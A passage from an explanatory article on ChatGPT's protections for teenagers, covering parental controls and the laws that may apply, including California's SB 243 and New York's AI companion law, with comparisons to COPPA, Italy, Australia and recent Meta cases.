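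OpenAI's help pages warn about these limits, but a parent is more likely to see a headline than a help page. It seems fair to hold OpenAI responsible for the impression its launch created, as well as for the accuracy of its help pages.

The critics still expect a good deal of parents. Tom Siegel, who leads the institute, told Fried that parents need to talk to their teenagers about the risks of AI and find them other support with homework and life. "We just can't outsource taking care of our kids to a tech product," he said. The disagreement is mainly about teenagers whose parents do none of this. Only OpenAI can protect them inside ChatGPT, so protections that nearly every teen needs should not depend on a parent linking accounts. Parents are better placed to decide what differs between families, such as bedtime or whether a 17-year-old needs voice mode.

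### What the law requires

Current law leaves most of these choices to OpenAI. The most relevant state law, California's SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", which it defines broadly as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must publish details of it. The procedure must include referring users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service.

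When an operator knows that a user is a minor, SB 243 adds further duties:

- it must tell the user that they are talking to AI;
- by default, it must remind the user at least every three hours during a continuing interaction to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- it must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images and direct encouragement of sexual conduct.

People injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention.

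New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. It also requires regular reminders that the user is not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Both laws were written with companionship in mind and exempt some business or productivity tools, so it is arguable whether they cover a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT. Its friendly replies to the institute's testers would strengthen the case that they do. If California's law applies, the three-hour sessions in which those testers saw no break reminder are also worth examining. Their accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area, but they moved between chats, and a court might not count that as one continuing interaction.

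Neither law requires a company to offer quiet hours, link a teen's account to a parent's or alert a parent about a crisis. OpenAI provides these features voluntarily, and neither law prevents it from changing or withdrawing them.

The Youth AI Safety Institute says a "new California law" will require OpenAI to turn off settings such as personalised advertising for teens in California. It says teens should not be able to turn these settings back on by themselves, even after unlinking from a parent. The institute does not name the law or say when it takes effect, but it cannot mean SB 243, which was already in force and has no such rule. It is therefore safer for Californian families to check these settings themselves than to assume the law has already changed them.

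Federal law does little to protect teenagers' data. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires verifiable parental consent only for children under 13, and OpenAI's minimum age for an account is 13. This helps explain how a 14-year-old can open one without OpenAI checking that a parent agrees.

Some other countries are stricter. An Italian law in force since October 2025 requires children under 14 to have a parent's consent before using AI, which affects the youngest ChatGPT users. Since March 2026, Australia's online-safety codes have required some chatbot providers to check users' ages and keep sexual and self-harm material from minors.

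In August 2026, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including those involving AI chatbots, according to TechRepublic. The same month, Meta settled claims that it had built Facebook and Instagram to addict children, Geo News reported. The settlement could cost Meta up to $18 billion and limits how teens use the two services. Neither outcome binds OpenAI, but both show that offering parental controls may not be enough to protect a company from liability for its design.

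Hemmadi reports that proposals under discussion in mid-2026 would go further. For example, a Canadian bill would require crisis procedures for human-like chatbots, and a plan in Manitoba would bar under-16s from chatbots.
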